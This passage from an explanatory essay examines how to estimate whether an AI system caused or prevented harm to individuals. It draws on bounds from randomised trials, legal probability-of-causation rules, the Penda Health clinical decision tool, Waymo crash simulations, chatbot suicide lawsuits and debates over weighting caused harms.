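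The same reasoning applies in principle to the 10,000 users. If the provider could repeatedly draw lots among them, the total number of harms would average 250 under either table, with a standard deviation of about 5 under Table A and 11 under Table B. The two tables therefore predict slightly different data, but the provider draws lots only once. A total of 270 harms would make Table A look unlikely, but it would fit a table with slightly higher harm rates in which the referral still hurt nobody.

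Christy and Kowalski apply the method to two real experiments. In one, 612 pregnant smokers received either usual care or payments for quitting, and 23% quit with payments compared with 8% without. The method's best estimate is that payments deterred nobody from quitting, but the range is from 0 to 12% of the women. In the other, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, compared with 43% when they had to opt in. The best estimate is that the opt-out default deterred 18% from agreeing, with a range from 0 to 30%. Christy and Kowalski say that the evidence is weak.

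*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) shows that the best estimate depends little on the true split. In large trials it is almost always at one end of the bounds, and which end depends on the two rates. If both rates are below 50%, or both are above it, the estimate is that the change hurts nobody. If one is below 50% and the other above, the estimate is the largest number hurt that the bounds allow. With harm rates of 3% and 2%, the provider would therefore get an estimate of no harms caused even if Table B were true.

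Christy and Kowalski's figures illustrate the problem. If 36% of the smokers had quit without payments and 50% with them, the average effect would still have been 14 percentage points, but the estimated share of smokers put off quitting by the payments would have risen from zero to 36%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that any test of monotonicity based on such data is nearly useless. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, its chance of detecting a violation, averaged over similar violations, is at most 12.6%. That limit falls to 5.06%, barely above the false alarm rate, for 100 people of whom at least five are helped and at least five are hurt. With 30 people, one test has a 31% chance of detecting a violation in which 18 are affected one way and 12 the other, but no chance if the split is 17 and 13.

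An earlier draft, *Counting Defiers* (2019), proposed a way to test whether an intervention would kill anyone in a trial. Christy and Kowalski now describe the method as a way of choosing the most likely split, no longer as a test, and argue that weak evidence is better than none. Their argument is reasonable if someone has to guess and knows how bad the guess may be. A provider should not use the method to claim that its change hurt nobody, because the method would nearly always give that answer when harms are rare.

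### When an AI system advises a person

Some of the most detailed work on effect classes concerns AI systems that advise human decision-makers. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. A judge in Wisconsin saw the score in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

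The researchers sorted arrested people by how detention would affect whether they committed a new crime. A case is "preventable" if the person would commit one only when released, "risky" if the person would commit one whether released or detained, and "safe" if the person would not commit one in either case. The monotonicity assumption rules out a fourth class, people who would commit a crime only when detained. The researchers could then estimate whether seeing the score made the judge stricter or more lenient within each class. Because the classes are defined by the effect of detention, they don't show whom the score itself harmed.

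Monotonicity would fail if detention made someone lose a job and the loss led to a crime. The study also assumes that the recorded information accounts for everything that affects both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. This is hard to accept because judges see and hear things in court that the dataset leaves out. In preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were tentative signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky.

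Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoid sorting people this way in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They ask whether the score reduces two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second kind is hard to count because nobody sees what those people would have done if released without bail, but the researchers show that the change in the number of mistakes can still be calculated.

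Suppose judges decide 2,000 cases and see the score in a randomly chosen 1,000. Without the score, they release 700 people without bail, of whom 560 commit no crime. With it, they release 720 without bail, of whom 590 commit no crime. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. Since 30 more of them go free with the score, about 30 fewer face unnecessary bail. We can calculate this without knowing how many such people each group contains. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

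In the Wisconsin data, showing the judge the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions. Following the score's recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. These are net figures, so the score could have corrected some decisions and made a similar number of others wrong.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri et al., 2024) estimates how often an AI system makes a person's decision worse. The system gives the person a shortlist of possible answers to a question, such as what a picture shows, and requires them to choose from it. It causes harm when the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

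One assumption is that a person who would pick the right answer from the full list would also pick it from any shortlist that includes it. The system can then cause harm only by leaving the right answer off the shortlist. Suppose people working alone identify 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the system's shortlists omit the right answer for 60 of the 1,000, including 40 that people had identified correctly. The system would then harm 4% of decisions. The developer can calculate this without showing anyone a shortlist, because the system can produce shortlists for pictures that people have already labelled.

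The assumption would fail if a shortlist made people doubt a correct first impression. Nobody can check this for a single decision, since a person can't see the same picture for the first time twice. The researchers also offer a weaker assumption about average accuracy, which an experiment can check, but it gives only bounds on the harm. Using people's answers from two earlier studies, they find that the shortlists that are best for average accuracy can cause more harm than longer ones, because they leave out the right answer more often.

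### Predictions for one person

A provider can't avoid these assumptions by training a model to predict the referral's effect on each user. Such a model estimates average effects for subgroups, even when it uses so many characteristics that every user gets a different number. If it predicts that the referral raises a vulnerable user's risk by 3.5 percentage points, that is the average effect for people like her. The prediction doesn't show whether the referral would harm her, protect her or make no difference.

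Mueller and Pearl calculate bounds for groups of people who share the same recorded characteristics, and suggest that narrow enough bounds could allow accurate decisions for individuals. But as Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the treatment's effect on an individual patient remains unknown even after the doctor has seen the outcome.

Some methods predict a range for each person's effect instead of a single value. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2021) adapts *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of its ranges. In a well-run randomised trial, the ranges contain the true individual effect for at least a chosen share of people, such as 95%, even if the model is poor.

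This is an achievement for outcomes such as blood pressure, but the 95% is an average over everyone. If the provider predicted "no effect" for each of its 10,000 users, it would be right about 9,900 of them if Table A were true and 9,500 if Table B were true. The prediction would reach 95% in both cases but be wrong about every person whom the referral harmed or spared. If the users all looked alike and the provider required 99.9%, the range for each of them would have to include harm, benefit and no effect.

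Researchers also sometimes classify people by how much they changed during a trial. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort an AI model playing someone in trouble. Each person had three conversations. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched short training videos, some did both, and a control group did neither. An AI grader scored how well they expressed empathy. The researchers then used the Reliable Change Index, as Cacioli did for model updates, to find people whose scores changed by more than measurement error would explain.

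| Training | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The coach clearly helped on average, and independent human raters tended to prefer the conversations that the AI grader scored higher. But "reliably improved" means that a person's score rose, which also happened to some people in the control group without any training. If we treat reliable improvement as a yes-or-no outcome and ignore sampling error, the usual bounds imply that the coach caused it in 18.7% to 21.6% of people and prevented it in up to 2.9%.

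Only one of the 231 people with the AI coach reliably declined, but the coach could have hurt people whose scores rose, because the index compares each person's later conversations with her own first one. If practice alone would have raised someone's score by five points and she gained only three with the coach, the coach held her back by two points even though she improved. To identify her, Kumar and colleagues would have to know how she would have done in the control group.

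## Judging whether the AI caused one known harm

Suppose a user got the early referral and was in hospital a month later. Her family, the provider or a court will want to know whether she would have been there without the referral. Because she got the referral and was harmed, she is in either the "harm caused" or the "harmed either way" class.

The chance that the change caused her harm is the *probability of necessity*, which statisticians who write about court cases usually call the probability of causation. In a group of similar users, it is the share whom the change harmed divided by p1, the share who came to harm with the change in place.

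### What a trial shows about one case

A randomised trial limits the share of harms caused, so it also limits the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the range as

max(0, p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1

Of the 155 vulnerable users who come to harm with the early referral, between 35 (23%) and all 155 do so because of it. For the 45 other users who come to harm with it, the range is 0 to 100%. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes such bounds as the best inference available without further information or assumptions. Sampling error would widen them, and in a trial with 5,000 users in each arm it would leave even the 23% lower bound uncertain.

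To apply the 23% to one woman, we have to regard her as similar to the vulnerable users in the trial. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) also requires that her exposure be unrelated to how she would respond, and that the same be true in the data. If staff had switched the referral on for her because they thought she was in danger, the trial's figure would not apply.

The top of the range is nearly always 100%. It is lower only when harm is fairly likely both with and without the change, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out. This is true of the 100 users whose risk was 80% without the referral and 70% with it. The referral caused at most 20 of the 70 harms that occur with it, or 29%, so the provider could argue that the referral probably didn't cause any particular one. When harms are rare, a provider can't make that argument from a trial alone.

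### The rule that the risk must double

In a typical civil case about a drug's side effect, according to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), both sides agree that the patient took the drug and suffered the side effect. She has to prove that she would not have suffered it without the drug, usually "on the balance of probabilities", which means a chance above 50%.

Courts have often turned this into a rule that the *relative risk*, which is p1 divided by p0, must be above 2. The bottom of the range above equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so if the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity is above 50%. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) uses the example of Ann, who died after an exposure that raised the number of deaths in a trial group from 12 to 30. The relative risk is 2.5, so the probability that the exposure caused her death is at least 60%.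 For our vulnerable users, the relative risk is 1.29, so a court applying the rule would reject the claim.

The court would be wrong to take that rejection to mean that the referral probably didn't cause the harm. A relative risk above 2 is enough to prove that causation is more likely than not, but a lower one doesn't prove the opposite. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* credits this warning to Robins and Greenland. In Table B, the relative risk is only 0.67, yet the referral causes all 200 harms that occur with it. The relative risk reflects only the *excess* cases, which are the harms that the change causes minus those it prevents.

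Some writers nevertheless treat the excess as the full probability of causation. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives a formula under which a relative risk of 5 means an 80% probability that the exposure caused a given case. The formula is exact only if the exposure protects nobody, a condition called monotonicity; otherwise, 80% is the minimum probability.

The result also depends on which people a court compares her with. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 vulnerable users live alone, and the referral raises the number harmed among them from 40 to 90 but lowers it from 80 to 65 among the other 600. The totals are still 120 and 155, but the relative risk for people living alone is 2.25. A woman who lived alone therefore now passes the test, with a probability of at least 56%. Her lawyer would want the court to compare her with vulnerable users who live alone, while the provider's lawyer would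 prefer a comparison with vulnerable users in general.

### Harms brought forward in time

Greenland and Robins also objected that some exposures make a harm happen sooner. *Causality and Association* explains that some people in the exposed group would have suffered the same outcome later anyway, which biases the relative risk in the defendant's favour. If a product made a thousand people die ten years early, a study that followed everyone until death would find the same number of deaths with and without it.

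The 90-day window can hide the same thing. Suppose 40 vulnerable users would have come to harm by day 30 without the referral, and 110 with it. By day 90, the figures are 120 and 155. The excess has shrunk from 70 to 35 because some of the people harmed early would have had a crisis within the 90 days anyway. But at least 70 people came to harm sooner than they otherwise would have, and for someone whose crisis came in the first month, the probability that she would have avoided a crisis that month without the referral is at least 64%. The provider should therefore publish the dates of the harms as well as the final totals. The dates can't settle whether a court should hold a company responsible for a crisis that came two months early.

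### Expert review at Penda Health

A group's harm rates leave out most of what we know about a particular case. Expert reviewers can read the records, check the order of events and look for other explanations. They then have to judge what would have happened without the AI.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has given reviewers unusually good evidence. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, could see the signals. For the rest, the tool ran silently and recorded what it would have shown.

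Independent doctors, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians could see the signals. These are average effects. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of them scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether an error caused harm that would not have happened otherwise is harder.

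Staff also filed 12 safety reports about patients who were harmed or nearly harmed. For each report, reviewers considered whether AI Consult had contributed or could have helped.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Clinician could not see the signals | Clinician had AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Its alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them | 3 | 3 |
| It failed to suggest anything safer | 0 | 3 |
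| It could not have helped, for example because the notes lacked the necessary details | 2 | 1 |
| Its advice created a new risk | 0 | 0 |

Both deaths in these reports are in the first row. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician couldn't see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

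Reviewers knew from the silent recordings what the tool would have shown, but they had to guess what the clinician would have done about it. By the end of the study, about 20% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert when clinicians could see the alerts, compared with 40% when they couldn't, so seeing an alert doesn't guarantee that a clinician will change course. The conclusion that the tool created no new risk is also partly a guess, because a clinician who relies on it to catch mistakes may check less carefully, and the notes wouldn't show that.

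We can test such verdicts by checking them against the totals. If AI Consult caused none of the seven incidents in its own group, all seven would have happened without it. The other group was slightly smaller, so it should have had six or seven similar incidents, plus any that the tool would have prevented. That group had only five reports, and reviewers thought that alerts might have prevented three of them. With so few reports, chance or a difference in how readily staff filed them could explain the mismatch. In a larger study, such a mismatch would be a good reason to doubt the reviewers.

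A later trial followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

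Independent reviewers concluded that the tool had caused none of the 33 serious events (27 hospital stays and six deaths). In the main analysis, 14 patients had a serious event with the tool and 17 without it. If the reviewers are right, all 14 would have had one anyway, and the tool prevented about three. But the totals would be the same if the tool had caused all 14 and prevented 17. That seems very unlikely given what we know about the tool, but the evidence against it is the reviewers' reading of the records. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to show that the tool is as safe as working without it, and that detecting modest differences in such rare events might take more than 100,000 patients.

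In the same trial, an expert panel judged 42 of the tool's 1,000 red alerts it examined to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which an AI system gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about one visit in 22, but a follow-up review found no patient who had come to harm as a result. Many primary care patients recover even after the wrong treatment, which may explain the result. The reviewers may also have attributed some of the harm to the illness.

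### Causality scales and restarting exposure

Drug safety specialists have long tried to make expert judgement more consistent by giving every reviewer the same questions. The best-known list is the Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. It asks ten questions about a suspected drug reaction, and each answer adds or subtracts points. A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means "probably", 1 to 4 means "possibly", and anything lower means "doubtful".

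Most of the scale's questions also apply to chatbots, though nobody designed it for them. Suppose a man begins to sleep badly after he starts talking to a companion chatbot at night. The case scores 2 points because the insomnia began after the exposure, 1 because it eased when he stopped, and 1 if earlier reports have firmly linked such chatbots to insomnia. It loses 1 because a stressful new job could also explain the insomnia. With the point for earlier reports, the total is 3, or "possibly". If he went back to the chatbot and the insomnia returned, the case would gain 2 more points and move up to "probably".

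The scale makes reviewers consider other causes and lets someone else check their answers. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the new job could have caused the insomnia by itself, which is the original question in another form. The points are also a matter of judgement. No one can check whether 5 points correspond to a 60% or a 90% chance of causation, because that would require cases in which we knew what would have happened without the drug.

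Stopping and restarting is the most informative item on the list because it provides new evidence about the person concerned. It relies on the same assumptions as Holland's light switch. People also tend to give up a product when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. When he restarts, he may sleep badly because he expects to. He could deal with the timing problem by stopping and restarting several times on randomly chosen dates, but his expectations could still affect his sleep because he would know when he was using the product.

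Like a crossover trial, the method suits only mild problems that come and go, and nobody should deliberately restart something that may have caused a crisis.

### Replaying the conversation

If the provider has kept the conversation, it can run the same messages through the original model and another version, many times each to allow for random variation. The results can show whether the harmful reply was unusual for one version or typical of both.

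Model versions can differ a lot on this kind of conversation. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and an AI grader labelled whether each reply answered the question directly. On the five questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, though not the highest, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. The formula for the probability of necessity implies that at least 57% of GPT-5.1's direct answers would not have been direct if GPT-5 had been answering, however we pair the two models' random draws.

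A direct answer isn't always harmful, and the test used single questions without a system prompt. To replay a real case, the provider would need the system prompt, anything the chatbot had stored about the user, and the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

Even a perfect replay shows only what the model would have said, so someone still has to judge how the user would have responded. The researchers, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. They found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. They did not track what happened to those users or to the many who did receive the resources.

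### Reconstructing car crashes

Engineers can replay more of the case when the harm is a car crash, because the laws of physics determine how a braking car moves. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, studied fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later ran driverless taxis. They used police records to reconstruct how the vehicles moved in 72 crashes, then replaced one human driver at a time with a simulation of Waymo's driving system.

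| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the dangerous situation | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across the car's path at the last moment. In one of these, Waymo's system lowered the estimated risk of serious injury only from 48% to 37%, and in another from 11% to 0.7%.

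This is much stronger evidence about individual cases than a reviewer's opinion, but it still depends on things nobody observed. The researchers used a single reconstruction for nearly every crash, left out most of the surrounding traffic and gave the simulated sensors average performance. They also had to assume that the other driver would have acted the same way. An earlier report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), used similar simulations to estimate what would have happened if test drivers hadn't taken over from the system. It warns that these simulations show what could have happened, not definitively what would have, and suggests giving each case a range of outcomes with probabilities.

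The results depend on the choice of cases as well as the physics. All 72 crashes killed someone when people were driving, so every case is either "harm prevented" or "harmed either way". The simulations could not reveal any harm that Waymo's system caused, however badly it drove in other situations. To look for such harms, researchers would have to start with crashes involving Waymo's cars and ask whether a human driver would have avoided them. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover crashes that the system might start.

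The baseline was also easy to beat, since the drivers in the study had all just failed to avoid a fatal crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one, a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In 16 dangerous situations based on the Chandler crashes, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions that the original drivers didn't, but only two more than the model driver, which prevented 10. No real person is always that attentive, so the fairest baseline for most purposes is probably somewhere between the original drivers and the model.

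### Deaths linked to chatbots

None of these methods works well for the most serious claims about chatbots. Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI after the suicide of a relative who had used their chatbots. The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT.

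Both accounts are partly about what ChatGPT wrote, including how often it suggested help, and the saved conversations can settle that part. They can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had written something else. An earlier risk also doesn't mean that he would have died anyway. In the referral example, the users whom the change certainly harms are the vulnerable ones, who are also at greatest risk without it.

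*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a chatbot raised that risk from 4% to 5%, the probability that it caused a particular death in the group would be between 20% and 100%. For real chatbots, nobody has reliable figures for the risk with or without the chatbot.

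Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that since clinicians often can't predict a suicide even in their own patients, we should distrust confident claims that a chatbot caused one. It cites a review which found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. The caution is justified, but the argument applies equally to confident claims that a chatbot made no difference. People can also sometimes explain an event they couldn't have predicted, as fire investigators regularly do. But investigators of a suicide have no equivalent of the physics that let Waymo's engineers rerun a crash.

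Court cases may not answer the question either. Techdirt reports that many of the lawsuits end in settlements, which leave no finding about causation. Even a verdict would apply a legal standard to one person's case, and a court can hold a company responsible for careless design without estimating how many other users the design harmed or helped.

Counting the linked deaths doesn't help much. Suppose an app has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. Even if the app had no effect, about 10,000 of its users would die by suicide that year, and many would have left conversations about their distress. If the app raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 100 more or fewer deaths. A journalist could find 50 deaths linked to the app in any of these three situations. Some may be in the "harm caused" class and others in the "harmed either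 way" class, and people whose deaths the app prevented can't appear among the linked deaths.

### Prevented harms leave no record

A family, a hospital or a reporter can investigate an incident in which an AI system harmed someone. If the system prevents a harm, there is no incident to investigate, and usually nobody knows that one would have happened.

Some people do believe they know that an AI prevented a harm. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a child's heart problem if AI Consult had not checked her work, and that he "would have just gone home". A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. We should take such accounts as seriously as those of bereaved families,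 with the same reservation that the person may not know what would have happened without the AI. Njeri has good grounds, because she knows what she had been about to do. A Replika user can say that the chatbot helped, but can't know whether a friend would have called that night instead.

Some harms that an AI causes are almost as hard to see as those it prevents. If a chatbot encourages a user's thoughts of self-harm, the transcript is strong evidence against it. But if it ends the conversation with a crisis line number and the user, feeling rejected, later comes to harm, the transcript shows that it followed the usual advice. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful. Miers and Yeh argue that the threat of lawsuits will push companies towards doing this. They don't estimate how many people it would hurt, and incident reports would be a poor way to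 measure that.

A provider can create some of the missing records as Penda did, by silently running the early referral for users who still have the present safeguard and logging each time it would have stepped in. If one of those users later came to harm, reviewers would know whether and when she would have received a referral. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the conversations in which the referral would have interrupted someone who stayed well, because any harm it would have caused is hidden among those.

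## Deciding on a change when the split is only bounded

Releasing the early referral to all 10,000 users would reduce the number who come to serious harm from 300 to 200, but it would harm between 35 and 200 people who would otherwise have been fine. If causing a harm is no worse than failing to prevent one, the provider can ignore this range and decide from the totals. If causing a harm is worse, the provider may have a reason to reject the referral even though it would reduce the total number of people who come to serious harm.

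### Why caused harms might count for more

The best-known reason is the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, take it to mean that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. They compare this to the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or steer it onto a side track and kill one.

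Richens and colleagues compare two treatments with the same survival rate, only one of which kills patients who would have recovered without it. They say that doctors systematically prefer the other treatment, while an algorithm based only on survival can't distinguish the two. In a model of drug doses based on trial data, they found that choosing doses by their average effect caused unnecessary harm, much of which could be avoided without making the drug less effective.

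In both examples, the caused harms can be avoided without giving anything up, so few people would object to using caused harm as a tie-breaker. The early referral is a harder choice because, if Table B is true, holding it back spares 200 people but leaves 300 others to be harmed.

No user knows in advance whether she is one of the 200 or one of the 300. If she knows only that the referral would lower her risk from 3% to 2%, she has a good reason to accept it. This weakens one argument for holding the change back, that the 200 never agreed to bear a risk for the benefit of the 300. The argument is stronger for vulnerable users, whose risk goes up.

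We also tend to hold people more responsible for what they do than for what they allow. That distinction is less convincing for the provider, because it also built the current safeguard and would be choosing to keep it.

A third argument for giving caused harms extra weight is that users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that it sometimes makes people worse. That would be a real loss, but it is a further effect on people's outcomes, so the provider should try to measure it directly. Giving caused harms extra weight for this reason as well would count the same effect twice.

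### The case for counting only outcomes

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out that giving a treatment to someone it would save and withholding it from someone it would kill each save one life. One of these choices counts for more than the other only if we treat giving the treatment as an action and withholding it as inaction.

This can make a decision depend on which option came first. Suppose Table B is true and the provider counts each caused harm as two prevented ones. Adopting the referral prevents 300 harms and causes 200, for a score of 300 − 400 = −100, so the provider doesn't adopt it. If the referral were already in place, withdrawing it would prevent 200 harms and cause 300, for a score of 200 − 600 = −400, so the provider would keep it.

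Sarvet and Stensrud describe another definition, *interventionist harm*, which means giving someone an option that is worse on average for people with her known characteristics. They argue that it is closer to modern medical ethics, where the question is whether a doctor met a standard of due care. A doctor meets that standard by choosing a treatment that trials have found as good as the alternative, even if a particular patient would have done better on the other. By this definition, the referral harms vulnerable users but not the others, and a large enough trial can establish that.

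Dawid and Senn call decisions based on counterfactual outcomes "dangerously misguided". On philosophical grounds, they doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under the treatment she doesn't get, since that would seem to require a deterministic universe. Their simplest objection is ethical. Treating exactly those patients whose known characteristics give them a better chance of recovery with the treatment produces at least as many recoveries as any other rule based on the same information. If giving extra weight to harms the treatment causes changes the decision, fewer patients recover.

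That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it already accepts that refusing to cause harm may lead to more harm in total. The argument does establish how much more, which for the early referral is 100 more people harmed.

### The Russian roulette argument

Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that extra weight for caused harms can lead to absurd decisions. In their Russian roulette example, switching from the gun that kills one player in six to the one that kills one in seven saves six players in every 42 and kills five, if the spins are independent. The argument then runs as follows:

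1. Count each death caused as −1 and each life saved as +0.5, so that a caused death has twice the weight.
2. The total is 6 × 0.5 − 5 = −2 for every 42 players, or −1/21 each.
3. A player who follows this rule keeps the gun that is more likely to kill him.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat the result of each spin as a fixed fact about the player. They would first work out each player's chance of survival with each gun, and only then apply the weights. That chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7 for everyone, a gain of 1/42. Nobody's chance falls, so the double weight never applies. Halving the gain gives +1/84, so the player should switch.

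In their snakebite example, where genes determine which antidote fails, this change makes no difference. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that someone might refuse to switch antidotes there, even though switching would save more people. They also describe a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each person's outcome is fixed here too, but the customers it would lose don't differ from the rest in any way that matters, so Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that it could make sense to treat the outcome as chance.

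The extra weight therefore depends on why some users do badly. Suppose the referral changes each user's risk by the average for her group, up for vulnerable users and down for everyone else. If we count only changes in people's risk, the referral causes 35 harms and prevents 135, the lowest numbers in the two ranges. The numbers would be higher only if risk changed differently for people within the same group, perhaps because of a trait the provider hasn't recorded.

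### A defence of counterfactual weights

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give the most complete reply to Gelman and Mikhaeil's claim that these weights violate the axioms of classical decision theory. Those axioms are conditions for consistent preferences between gambles. For example, *transitivity* requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Koch and colleagues prove that the weights satisfy all the axioms if preferences apply to both potential outcomes rather than just the one that happens. A provider can therefore consistently prefer Table A to Table B, even though 200 people come to harm with the change in both.

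They also criticise the proposed remedy because the original weights cover only people who live or die, and can be extended to chances of survival in many ways. One extension favours the new gun. Another gives the same results as the first whenever survival is certain or impossible, but still gives −1/21 for the switch. They add that under the remedy, someone choosing between two options picks the one with the higher survival rate, so the extra weight has no effect.

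To show that the roulette result can be reasonable elsewhere, Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to bail. Suppose 83% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if released without bail, and 86% would if they had to pay cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might release everyone without bail because she gives more weight to the harm the state causes by demanding bail than to the harm it prevents.

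The proof rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but people can be consistent and still choose badly. Koch and colleagues say that the right weights depend on the setting and that decision-makers, not statisticians, should choose them. They don't recommend keeping the worse gun. Their bail example is less persuasive, because cash bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, including people whose behaviour it doesn't change. The judge could count that burden against bail without considering who would have been rearrested without bail.

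### When there are three versions

Another problem appears when a provider compares several versions two at a time. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates it with invented trials of tuberculosis treatments.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
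| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Between half and two-thirds of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so the doctors adopt them. Between half and two-thirds do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so the doctors switch again. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would have done better with no treatment than with the weak antibiotics they now get.

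The same thing could happen with three successive model releases, each of which passes a comparison with the one before. Koch and colleagues reply that the cycle disappears if the decision-maker compares all three options on one scale. The choice between two of them may then depend on the third, which some people will find almost as strange. A provider can catch the problem by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline.

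### Three decision rules for the 10,000 users

Suppose the provider decides that a caused harm counts *w* times as much as a prevented one. If the referral causes *c* harms, it prevents *c* + 100. The net benefit, measured in prevented harms, is

(c + 100) − wc = 100 − (w − 1)c

If *w* is 1, the net benefit is 100 whatever the split. For higher weights, the split matters.

| Weight of a caused harm | Net benefit if 35 caused | Net benefit if 200 caused |
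|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 82.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 65 | −100 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 |
| 4 | −5 | −500 |

The provider breaks even at a weight of 1.5 if the referral causes 200 harms, and at about 3.9 if it causes 35. Below 1.5, releasing the referral to everyone is better than keeping the present safeguard for any number of harms in that range, and above 3.9 it is worse. Between those weights, the answer depends on the actual number of harms, which the provider can't learn from the trial, so it needs a rule for deciding without that number.

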